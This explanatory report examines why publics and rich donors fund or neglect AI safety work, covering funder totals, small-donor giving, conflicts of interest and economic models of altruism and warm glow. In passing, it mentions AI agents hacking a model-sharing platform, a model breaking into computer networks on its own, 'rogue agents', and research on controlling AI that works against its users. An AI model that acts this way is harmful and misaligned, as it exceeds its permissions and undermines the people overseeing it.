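# Why donors and publics fund or neglect work on long-term AI risk

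## The gap between concern about AI and money for AI safety

AI safety work is research, policy work and campaigning that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. AI companies and governments fund some of this work. Much of the rest depends on donations, most of which come from a handful of very rich people. Many members of the wider public worry about AI, but the public donates very little.

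Economists and psychologists have studied for decades why people give to some causes and not others. Most of their experiments concern hunger, disease and disaster relief, so it is unclear how far the results apply to AI.

### What a gift buys

Much of the money pays for people's time. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to the field with mentors, takes about a hundred fellows twice a year. Ryan Kidd, writing to possible donors on its behalf, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by the funding platform Manifund, reports that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, gives smaller sums of up to $20,000 at a time for projects, events or travel after a fifteen-minute application.

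The largest gifts create or enlarge institutions. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's biggest funder, and is itself funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) says that campaign groups get far less and calls them "very underfunded" beside the rest of the field. Gates founded one such group, so this is an advocate's judgement.

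Kidd reported that 80% of MATS fellows who took part before 2025 work on AI safety, but nobody can measure how much their careers lower the chance of a catastrophe. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can point to trials in which researchers compared deaths in villages that received nets with deaths in villages that did not.

### Why the long-term part is speculative

A cause is speculative if its harm has not yet happened and nobody can measure from past cases how likely the harm is or how much money would change that likelihood. Human extinction through AI and a permanent loss of human control both fit this description. There have been no earlier takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so estimates rest on judgement, and people dispute them. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites one such estimate, from a survey of experts and skilled forecasters.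 They thought that if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028. They were informed and thought carefully, but they had no record to show whether fivefold was a better estimate than twofold or tenfold.

The effect of a gift is equally hard to determine. In the 2026 exercise *using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, the organisers took 18 public funding proposals in AI safety and chose an outcome to forecast for each. They then considered gifts of nothing, part of the sum requested, and all of it. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, the outcome was that a leading AI company or a government institute documents its use of those tools in an official evaluation. This is a sensible outcome to forecast, but it is far removed from preventing a catastrophe. The organisers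 left out proposals that did not suit a chosen outcome, and they noted that community spaces and awareness campaigns are hard to fit to one. They also warned that other donors may fund a project when one donor does not, so a forecast for a gift of zero does not assume that the project receives no money.

Some funders would object to the word "speculative". Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, wrote in 2026 that the risks were "no longer hypothetical" and pointed to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can break into computer networks on its own. Coefficient Giving's 2026 post mentions a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents working together. These funders are partly right, because donors can now look up past cases of such harms. Extinction and permanent loss of control still have no past cases, so "speculative" fits the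 long-term part of AI safety, though it fits the rest less well each year. An experiment from a few years ago that presented AI risk as a purely imaginary future may be a poor guide to how people respond today.

Who benefits may also affect whether people give. Longtermism holds that protecting people who will live far in the future is a leading moral priority. On that view, most of the loss from extinction lies in lives that would never begin, and people who may never be born cannot appear in an appeal or thank a donor. But people can care about AI risk without being longtermists. Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks transformative AI may arrive soon, while acknowledging that the projections are uncertain. If it arrives within a few years, the people at risk are alive now.

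### Both halves of the puzzle

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys with random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Few of these people are mass donors to AI safety, meaning members of the public who give ordinary sums. The field relies instead on major donors, the people and foundations that give millions a year. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving alone to give about $1 billion in 2026.

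The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that warns that smarter-than-human AI could wipe out humanity, held its first fundraiser in six years in December 2025. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, an average of a little over $5,000 each. Only about 50 of them gave around $5,000 or more, so a typical gift was well below the average. Soon afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times the fundraiser's total. MIRI counts all its anonymous donors as one, so the true number of donors is somewhat higher, but it is still tiny compared with 73% of American adults, which is well over 150 million people.

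### The ladder of support

Several steps separate worrying about a problem from paying to reduce it, and each usually requires more of a person than the one before.

1. Concern: the person tells a pollster that AI worries them.
2. Ranking among issues, or salience: how high the person places AI among all the issues they care about.
3. Policy support: the person favours a law or rule. In the Quinnipiac poll 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies, and in an AP-NORC poll, in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.
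4. Stated intention: the person says they would sign, volunteer or give.
5. Signing a real petition.
6. Giving real money.

The order is rough. Someone may give because a friend asked, without ranking AI highly. Many donation experiments also fit imperfectly near the top, because participants are choosing whether to give to charity from a small bonus the researchers provided. The money is real, but people may give away a windfall more easily than their wages.

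An invented example shows why the steps need separate treatment. Suppose a charity writes to 2,000 people. A randomly chosen half receive a letter with an extinction framing, which leads with AI ending or permanently disempowering humanity. The other half receive a near-term framing, which leads with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs or harm to children. Afterwards, 60% of the extinction group say they are very worried about AI, against 45% of the near-term group. Six per cent of the extinction group and five per cent of the near-term group put AI among their top three issues. Forty people in each group sign the charity's petition. Ten people in the extinction group and eleven in the near-term group donate.

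The charity could truthfully announce that its extinction letter increased strong worry by a third, but it would have raised no more money. Readers can say they are worried without giving anything up, and they are asked while the letter is fresh in their minds. Before donating, they have to weigh the gift against rent and other charities, and believe that this charity can do something about the problem.

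Getting ten donors for one letter and eleven for the other does not prove that the two letters raise money equally well. When one person in a hundred gives, a test needs roughly 43,000 people per letter to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% at the usual statistical threshold. That rise would be worthwhile for a fundraiser, since it means a fifth more donors. A thousand people per letter is enough to answer the question about worry but far too few to detect a difference of this size in giving. Some findings of "no effect" on giving therefore mean only that the study was too small to detect one.

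### How the experiments work

The letters in the example were assigned at random, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. If they later differ by more than luck would produce, the message caused the difference. In a survey experiment, recruited respondents are randomly shown different messages and then answer questions. A field experiment is a randomised trial in an ordinary setting, such as real fundraising letters or adverts, and the people in it usually don't know they are being studied. Survey experiments are cheaper, but they mostly provide evidence on the lower steps of the ladder. Field experiments provide more convincing evidence on the top two.

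Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, which stops them from running twenty comparisons and reporting only the one that came out well. Replication means repeating a study with new participants, preferably by a different team. Some famous results in psychology have shrunk or vanished when repeated. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and inherits their faults, especially if journals publish the successes and not the failures.

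Effect size, written d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. If one group rates its worry at 5.4 on a ten-point scale, another rates it at 5.0, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, then d = (5.4 − 5.0) / 2 = 0.2, which is conventionally small. A random person from the more worried group would have a higher score than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. An effect of that size can be valuable to a charity that reaches millions of people cheaply, but it is unlikely to explain on its own why most people worry about AI while almost nobody gives money to AI safety.

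### Explanations for the gap

Research on giving suggests four possible explanations for this gap. One is the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to give more to one named or pictured person than to a statistical group. A catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to name or picture.

Donors may also show scope neglect, meaning that the amount they are willing to pay hardly rises with the number of lives at stake or the size of the harm. A leading argument for AI safety work is the enormous size of what could go wrong, but donors who show scope neglect will give about as much as they would to prevent something much smaller.

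Psychological distance is how remote something feels in time, place, social closeness or likelihood. An AI takeover can feel far off and unlikely whatever timelines experts give. If that feeling discourages giving, messages that make the harm feel closer should increase donations, which is part of the case for near-term framing.

The last candidate explanation is cause choice, meaning which problem people give to rather than whether or how much they give. Someone with $100 may prefer a guaranteed meal for a hungry child to a tiny and unknown reduction in a vast risk, even if the second option has the higher expected value (the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability). Warm glow, the private satisfaction of giving, could push the same way. It does not depend on how much good the gift does, so a donor can get it just as well from giving to the local food bank and has little reason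 to look for a less familiar cause.

All four candidate explanations attribute the gap to how people respond to need. Another obvious explanation is that people doubt the risk, or doubt that giving helps. A person can tell a pollster that they are "somewhat concerned" about human survival and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing harm autonomously, so part of the concern is about misuse rather than loss of control. Doubt about giving is also reasonable for newcomers, since even people who study AI safety proposals closely have trouble forecasting what a gift would achieve.

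People may also not donate because they think reducing AI risk is the government's job. Worry about inflation does not lead people to donate either. Someone can consistently want independent safety standards and give nothing to AI charities, since a legislature can impose standards and a small donor cannot.

Another possible explanation is that hardly anyone has asked the public to give. MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025. Several of the funds listed in Manifund's bulletin are for large donors only. Coefficient Giving is recruiting people who give over $250,000 a year, and the private funds at Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, start at $100,000. The bulletin mentions no minimum donation for Manifund's own platform or the Transformative AI Fund, which makes early-stage grants, but few people outside the field are likely to have heard of either.

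These explanations lead to different predictions. If people don't give because the harm feels distant, a message that makes it feel close should raise giving even among readers whose estimate of the risk stays the same. If they don't give because they doubt the risk or the charity, the same message should work only to the extent that it raises their estimate of the risk or persuades them that the charity can help. If they don't give because nobody has asked, a competent appeal should bring in money from people who already worry, and how it is framed should matter much less than whether they are asked.

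## Who pays for AI safety, how much, and the reasons they give

Manifund lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety, with estimates of what each gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. For funders that also support other causes, it counts only their AI safety funding. These are the figures for 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
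|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that does not seek donations | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; also Moskovitz from 2026 | 35 | 64 |
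| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Several donors | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | not listed | about 10 |
| Manifund | Donors on its platform | 6 | 8 |
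| Transformative AI Fund | Donations; formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **about 1,850** |

Coefficient Giving gave $409 million of the $566 million given in 2025, or 72%. Longview came next with 11%, then SFF with 6%. Manifund expects the total to more than triple in 2026. Coefficient's share would fall to about 54%, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation has started to give and because Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis plan to give much more. Coefficient would still give four times as much as any other funder.

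### How far to trust the totals

Manifund describes many of its numbers as best guesses. Its $409 million for Coefficient Giving is the sum of two public grant lists, with $324.3 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) at $351 million. Using that figure lowers Coefficient's share of the total only to 69%.

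The $1 billion for 2026 is probably all for AI, although Manifund's notes describe it as money for catastrophic risks, which would include engineered pandemics. In September, Coefficient said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI work alone, and it counted its biosecurity grants separately. In May, Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, had also expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give.

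AI safety groups will not spend all of that this year, though. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* adds that roughly half of this is a one-off surge for global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. If the other half went to AI, nothing would remain for biosecurity or farm animals, which Coefficient also funds. The most likely explanation is that the AI figure includes grants that run for several years. Coefficient's latest grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is $68 million over three years. Redwood Research, which develops ways to control AI systems that might work against their users, will get more than $70 million over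 two years.

The evidence for some of the other rows is weaker. Manifund's figure of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation starts from a statement in June that staff were finalising more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants. The foundation had not published a list of those grants by November. Its resilience programme also covers pandemics, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so some of the money will go to work outside AI safety. The $200 million figure for Longview comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

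Double counting is a smaller problem. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's platform, so that money appears in two rows, but it is only 0.3% of the total. The overlap will be larger in 2026, when BlueDot will pass on some of Coefficient's money.

The table also omits AI companies' own safety research and political money, such as the $20 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation. Public databases lag behind actual grants. For example, Coefficient's own grants list does not include its $160 million grant to Resolution. Manifund's larger database, Trace, holds about $3.5 billion in grants from more than 800 funders since 2007. It includes hundreds of smaller funders, but they are too small to change the overall pattern much.

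### Fewer donors than funders

Counting organisations makes the field look more diverse than it is, because the same few people fund several of them. SFF had only one funder, Tallinn, until Moskovitz joined its main 2026 round. Tallinn is paying $34.1 million of that round and Moskovitz $29 million. When Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026, its provisional list of first-round funders listed Tallinn at $10 million and Moskovitz at about $5 million.

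Coefficient Giving also directed over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), but that covers all its causes, and global health has attracted much of the outside money in recent years. If Good Ventures does give about $1 billion to AI in 2026, Moskovitz and Tuna, a married couple, will provide more than half of the funding in the table.

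About 95% of the money in 2025 came from five funders that existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. Public worry about AI has become widespread since then, but it had brought in hardly any new major donors by 2025. Growth came mainly from existing funders. Coefficient's AI commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it committed slightly more than its 2025 total in August 2026 alone.

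New funders are more visible in 2026, and the largest is the OpenAI Foundation. Beckers, founder of the investment firm BIT Capital, committed €50 million in September, to be spent over three to seven years.

In March 2026, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because staff might spend their time setting up new organisations that would absorb large grants later. By September, its AI giving was on track to nearly triple.

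Coefficient said in September that staff time was the main limit on what it could do. Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, expected each new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and wrote that without the hire, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter who has assessed grants for SFF doubted this, saying that five well-known groups could each use another $10 million at once. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want a wider range of funders, others were waiting to be investigated, and others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard.

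AI safety may be neglected in the sense that its budget is tiny compared with the danger, but that does not mean good projects lack a willing donor. In 2026 some of them seem to be waiting for someone with time to read their proposals. Still, the largest donor's money cannot fully replace money from others. In 2025 Coefficient Giving wrote that many of its grantees want only a minority of their budget from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. This matters most in policy work, where a conservative group benefits from conservative funders and a European one from European funders. Coefficient estimated that it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own next grant. It was trying to recruit those donors, and it did not publish the calculation.

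### What the public gives

None of the funders publishes a figure for ordinary members of the public. The nearest evidence comes from the channels that accept modest gifts.

Users of Manifund's platform gave $5.9 million to projects in 2025, including $1.75 million from AISTOF. The Long-Term Future Fund, which took donations from the public, made grants of $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. MIRI's fundraiser brought in $1.8 million. Excluding AISTOF, which is not a mass donor, the three sources' totals add up to about $7 million, a little over 1% of what the major funders gave. That is less than five cents for each of the more than 150 million American adults who are worried about AI and human survival.

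The true figure could be lower, because some of the money on Manifund comes from rich individuals, or higher, because many charities raise money directly and do not say how much comes from small gifts. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants are also only a rough guide to what donors gave it. Even if the true figure were five times this estimate, mass donors would still provide well under a tenth of the field's money.

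Small donors also have fewer options than before. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million and is still raising money. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, for which it had sought donations on a public forum. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports just over $1 million in AI risk grants from its catastrophic risks fund over those six months.

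Small gifts once had a clearer role. In December 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* argued that Coefficient could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000 or needed money fast. Smaller donors could fund those groups first, and Coefficient could then give more to the successful ones. BlueDot now does much of this early funding. It has made 1,181 rapid grants worth $3.5 million, averaging about $3,000, and in 2025 Coefficient gave it $25.6 million over three years. A person with $3,000 to give can still find a project, but competes with a professional team that decides in about five days.

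### Government money

Governments pay for AI safety work through research agencies and institutes that test AI models. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million, also has support from Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a programme called AI Forge with CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models. The programme offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control and related problems.

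The British case shows that public, philanthropic and company money can be hard to separate. Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and that philanthropy can build expertise that regulators will later hire. On that view, donations are a temporary substitute for public spending. A more general argument is that governments should pay for protection that benefits everyone, because each person can enjoy it without contributing. By the same reasoning, many causes would get too little private money, but some of them attract far more than AI safety does.

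### Comparison with other causes

Berger's comparison for the coming wave of AI wealth also gives a sense of scale. Berger said that $40 billion a year would be less than a tenth of total American philanthropy, so that total must exceed $400 billion. The $566 million in Manifund's list for 2025 is under 0.15% of that, and the expected sum for 2026 is under 0.5%. (Some of the listed funders are European, so these shares are slightly too high.)

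Coefficient's 2025 post put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. That is about as much as Manifund counts for 2025, even though Coefficient's own AI giving doubled between those years, so the two estimates probably define AI safety differently. The 2023 climate figure is 16 to 27 times Manifund's 2025 total for AI safety but only five to eight times its expected total for 2026.

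AI safety funding compares better with funding for other catastrophic risks. Coefficient committed $65 million to biosecurity in 2025, less than a fifth of its AI figure. This comparison covers only one funder's priorities, and governments also spend on pandemic preparedness through their health agencies. Some private funding for reducing nuclear risk has been shrinking. The MacArthur Foundation, for decades one of the largest funders, decided in 2021 to wind down its programme.

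Taxpayers fund defence against asteroids even though large impacts are very rare. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to see whether it could change the asteroid's path. The mission cost a little over $300 million and shortened the time the asteroid takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour. Astronomers can estimate the danger by counting craters and tracking asteroids, and the test measured what the money achieved. Researchers cannot measure the danger of an AI takeover, or the effect of spending to prevent one, in these ways.

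Rarity alone does not explain neglect. Climate change and asteroids differ in most other ways, but scientists can measure both problems, and donors or officials can see some result. A handful of cases is limited evidence, though. For asteroids, NASA already existed and had the rockets, and no industry loses money when someone deflects one, whereas AI companies may resist rules that would slow them down.

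### Why the largest donors say they give

Moskovitz and Tuna were open to any cause, not set on AI, when they founded Good Ventures in 2011. In their letter *Our Story*, they recall that most people advised them to follow their passions, which was not much help. A turning point came when Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell told them that adding iodine to salt cheaply prevents a leading cause of intellectual disability. Good Ventures and GiveWell then began the project that became Coefficient, which looks for problems that are important, neglected by others and possible to make progress on.

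Most of the couple's largest grants have gone to causes with measurable results. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) lists at least $300 million for the Malaria Consortium, $200 million for Evidence Action and $100 million for Helen Keller International, all global health organisations.

In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview published by Stanford's centre on philanthropy (PACS), Tuna says that global health felt "very tangible" and was where her heart was for most of her time in philanthropy. When Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, she was glad that colleagues were working on it but did not fully share their urgency. She changed her mind as evidence of AI progress accumulated and because she trusted the colleagues closest to it, not because of any single argument.

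Berger gives a similar account. He worked on global health for most of his time at the organisation and was at first sceptical that AI work was as important, or as likely to succeed, as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it did not. He explained the original decision to Smith by calling the risk "a low probability, but a really big outcome", which was enough to justify the attention. He also thinks philanthropy should pay for things that have a strong ethical case but no market or majority support.

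That is an expected-value argument, which many people are supposed to find unappealing. The people who acted on it also describe the usual reactions. Tuna felt more for tangible problems, and Berger doubted that the work would succeed. Neither had to overcome that alone, because specialists at their organisation made the decisions. Tallinn also delegates. Twelve part-time recommenders assessed proposals for SFF's main 2026 round, and about 40 other people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants. Someone deciding what to do with $50 has no such staff and has to rely on their own sense of how likely and how close the danger is.

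The donors gave these accounts of their own choices years later, when AI had become a major public issue and early support for AI safety looked wise. Coefficient is also trying to persuade other rich people to join it, so it has reason to present its decisions as careful and far-sighted. The grant records provide a partial check. In 2019, Coefficient gave $250,000 in its first grant to the programme that became MATS, which was then a side project run by students. This confirms that the funders paid early, when few others were interested, but not why they did. A donor who valued the respect of a small circle of AI researchers might have made the same grants.

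There is also no comparison group. Other billionaires presumably heard the same arguments and gave to hospitals or universities, but they have not written letters explaining why they turned AI safety down. Without their accounts, we cannot know which part of Tuna's experience made the difference. Watching AI improve for years may have raised her estimate of the risk, or made a risk she already accepted feel closer.

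Tallinn has supported the field for longer than almost anyone. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* describes his role in founding and funding the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His published priorities for SFF concentrate on limiting AI development through measures such as speed limits, liability laws, off-switches, certification of data centres and committees with a veto. He also wants to fund examples of AI that does good, such as in healthcare. This agenda is more restrictive than that of Coefficient Giving, which presents its work as an effort to support technological progress while preventing the worst catastrophes.

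Beckers, one of the newer donors, has so far explained his giving mostly through what the GTR fund supports, which is people at any career stage working on loss of control, cybersecurity, concentration of power and other risks. His sister Lisa Beckers, who runs the foundation behind the fund, said at the launch that the field needed more people and "more independent capital".

The seven co-founders of Anthropic have promised far more than any of these donors, pledging 80% of their wealth, and for a different reason. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked the pledge to inequality and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Almost any kind of giving could address that concern. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*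 estimated that the pledges would be worth $37.8 billion if the company went public at its February 2026 valuation, about 20 times everything Manifund expects the field to receive this year. But the co-founders may not give all they have pledged. Coacci notes that some signatories of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth, have not kept their word.

### Donors who own part of the industry

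Several of these donors have a financial interest in the companies whose products they want to make safer. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. Moskovitz has since moved a stake worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns, so he and Tuna will not profit from it personally. The amount they can give away will still depend on Anthropic's value.

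Tallinn has publicly defended his policy, which is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that his giving grows with his wealth, and that it is needed most if AI progresses fast, which is also when AI investments do well. He accepts that investing can look like approval, and says this gave him pause. But he thinks Anthropic would have raised the money anyway, and it is not obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had refused to invest.

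The OpenAI Foundation's position is more awkward, because it owns a large part of OpenAI and one of OpenAI's co-founders, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its AI resilience team. It has no application route for AI safety work, and without a list of grants, outsiders cannot check whether it funds anyone who criticises the company. Inside Philanthropy, a trade publication that Manifund cites, reported in September that the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

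Critics also suspect donors with ties to Anthropic of avoiding groups that want to stop or slow AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Berger denies that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation". Moskovitz's $10 million for MIRI is evidence against the claim that these donors avoid all such groups, since Transformer listed MIRI and PauseAI among the groups least likely to receive money from Anthropic shares. But one gift by Moskovitz is weak evidence about how Coefficient's staff treat other groups. Coefficient's grant records would also look the same whether its staff rejected PauseAI US to serve Anthropic or because they doubted that its campaigns work.

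Funders and grantees handle conflicts of interest in different ways. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that by default it would give its shares in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its AI policy grants cannot raise the value of its own holdings. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies, their employees or governments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer checked in early 2026, MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and the research group FAR.AI had published no policy on donations from AI company staff. Transformer discloses a conflict of its own, since Coefficient is its main funder.

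Having several funders may protect a group's independence less than it appears to. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) presents five principal supporters as a diverse group: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund got its money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropists including Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, who was SFF's only funder at the time. Coefficient has supported the Georgetown centre. The five funders are therefore linked to one another, and some of the money comes indirectly from the companies whose models FAR.AI studies.

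In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would hold about $370 billion for philanthropy if both companies listed on the stock market. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI will then depend on AI share prices, and that its budget would shrink in a crash, just when the case for scrutiny was strongest. Tallinn's view is nearly the opposite. Who is right depends on why prices fall. If AI progress has stalled, the danger probably shrinks along with the budget. But if a price war has wiped out profits, or a serious accident has frightened investors, the models will be as dangerous as before and there will be less money to check them.

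## What economic theory predicts about giving to prevent catastrophe

If safety research prevents an AI catastrophe, everybody benefits, including people who never paid for the research. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, because one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can exclude the people who did not pay. Flood defences are another example. People who expect to benefit anyway have a reason to let others pay, which economists call free riding.

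### The same $30 as a tax and as a gift

Suppose a government is considering a $10 billion programme that would cut the risk of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. The country has 330 million people, each of whom values their own life at $10 million. Economists derive such figures from what people pay for small reductions in risk, or from the extra wages they want for dangerous jobs, not from what they would accept in exchange for certain death. If 10,000 workers each want $1,000 more to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they want $10 million for one expected death.

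Each citizen therefore gains $1,000 of expected value from the programme. If they split the cost equally, each would pay about $30 in tax, which even an entirely selfish person should accept.

Without the tax, the same person could still give $30 to the programme. If the programme's effect is proportional to its budget, the gift cuts the risk of extinction by 3 in 10 trillion, which is worth $0.000003 to the giver. It is worth the same to every other citizen, so the total benefit is about $990. A selfish person can consistently support the tax and refuse to donate, because the tax makes everyone else pay too. Such a person has little reason to vote either, since one ballot almost never decides an election, but voting takes only a few minutes.

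*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) makes a similar calculation with real policies. They estimate that a ten-year package against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost under $400 billion, of which AI safety and governance might need up to $10 billion. They assume the package would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $646 billion even with a low value per life and heavy discounting for delay. Yet they write that "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest".

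The 0.1-point figure is their judgement. They defend it by imagining a thousand worlds that fit current evidence and arguing that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This claim is hard to dispute or check.

Governments can also free ride, because one country's programme protects all the others. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

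### What altruism adds

Most people are not entirely selfish. In the example, each dollar produces $33 of benefit, so anyone who values a dollar's benefit to a stranger at more than about three cents should give. But an altruist would also compare causes. The programme costs about $300,000 per American life saved in expectation, or $12,500 per life if it protects all 8 billion people on Earth. GiveWell estimates that its top malaria charities save a life for several thousand dollars. The programme may therefore be well worth funding for a government but not the best choice for a generous individual.

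In the standard model of altruism, a donor's satisfaction, or utility, is U(x, G), where x is the donor's own consumption and G is the total that everyone gives. The donor wants the work done and does not care who pays for it. The model therefore predicts that if the government taxes this donor $1 and spends it on the cause, the donor will give exactly $1 less.

Suppose each person's utility is U = 0.99 ln x + 0.01 ln G, where x is their own spending and G is total giving, so someone acting alone would give 1% of their wealth. A person with $10 billion then gives $100 million. Nobody with less than $9.9 billion adds anything, because they value a dollar of their own spending more than a dollar added to the $100 million. If two people have $10 billion, each gives about $50 million and the total hardly changes.

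*Identifying the free riders* (Andreoni and McGuire, 1993) describes a general way to find who will give, which starts by calculating how much others would have to give before each person stopped giving. It then takes the person with the highest level and adds others in descending order until the money already given is enough to stop the next person from giving. Making incomes more equal can also reduce the total given, a consequence that Bergstrom, Blume and Varian derived in 1986 and that Andreoni and Kanbur list in *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (2007).

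Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in the standard economic model of giving, the share of people who give falls towards zero as the population grows. This looks a lot like AI safety, where a few billionaires supply most of the money. But it doesn't describe charity in general, since millions of people give to large charities such as the Red Cross.

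### Warm glow

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, fixed this by adding the donor's own gift, g, to the utility function, which becomes U(x, G, g). The gift now counts twice, once because it adds to the total and once because the donor enjoys having given it. That second part is the warm glow. A common form of the function is

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g,

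where α is the strength of altruism and β the strength of warm glow. The donor gives until the last dollar is worth as much as a gift as it would be in their own pocket:

(1 − α − β) / x = α / G + β / g.

Suppose a person with $50,000 has α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, so altruism is ten times as strong as warm glow. If other people have already given $1 billion, this person gives about $50. The altruism term, α / G, where G is total giving, is then 0.00000000001. The warm-glow term, β / g, where g is the person's own gift, is about 0.00002, or two million times larger. If higher stakes made the altruism term ten thousand times larger, the gift would rise by only about 25 cents.

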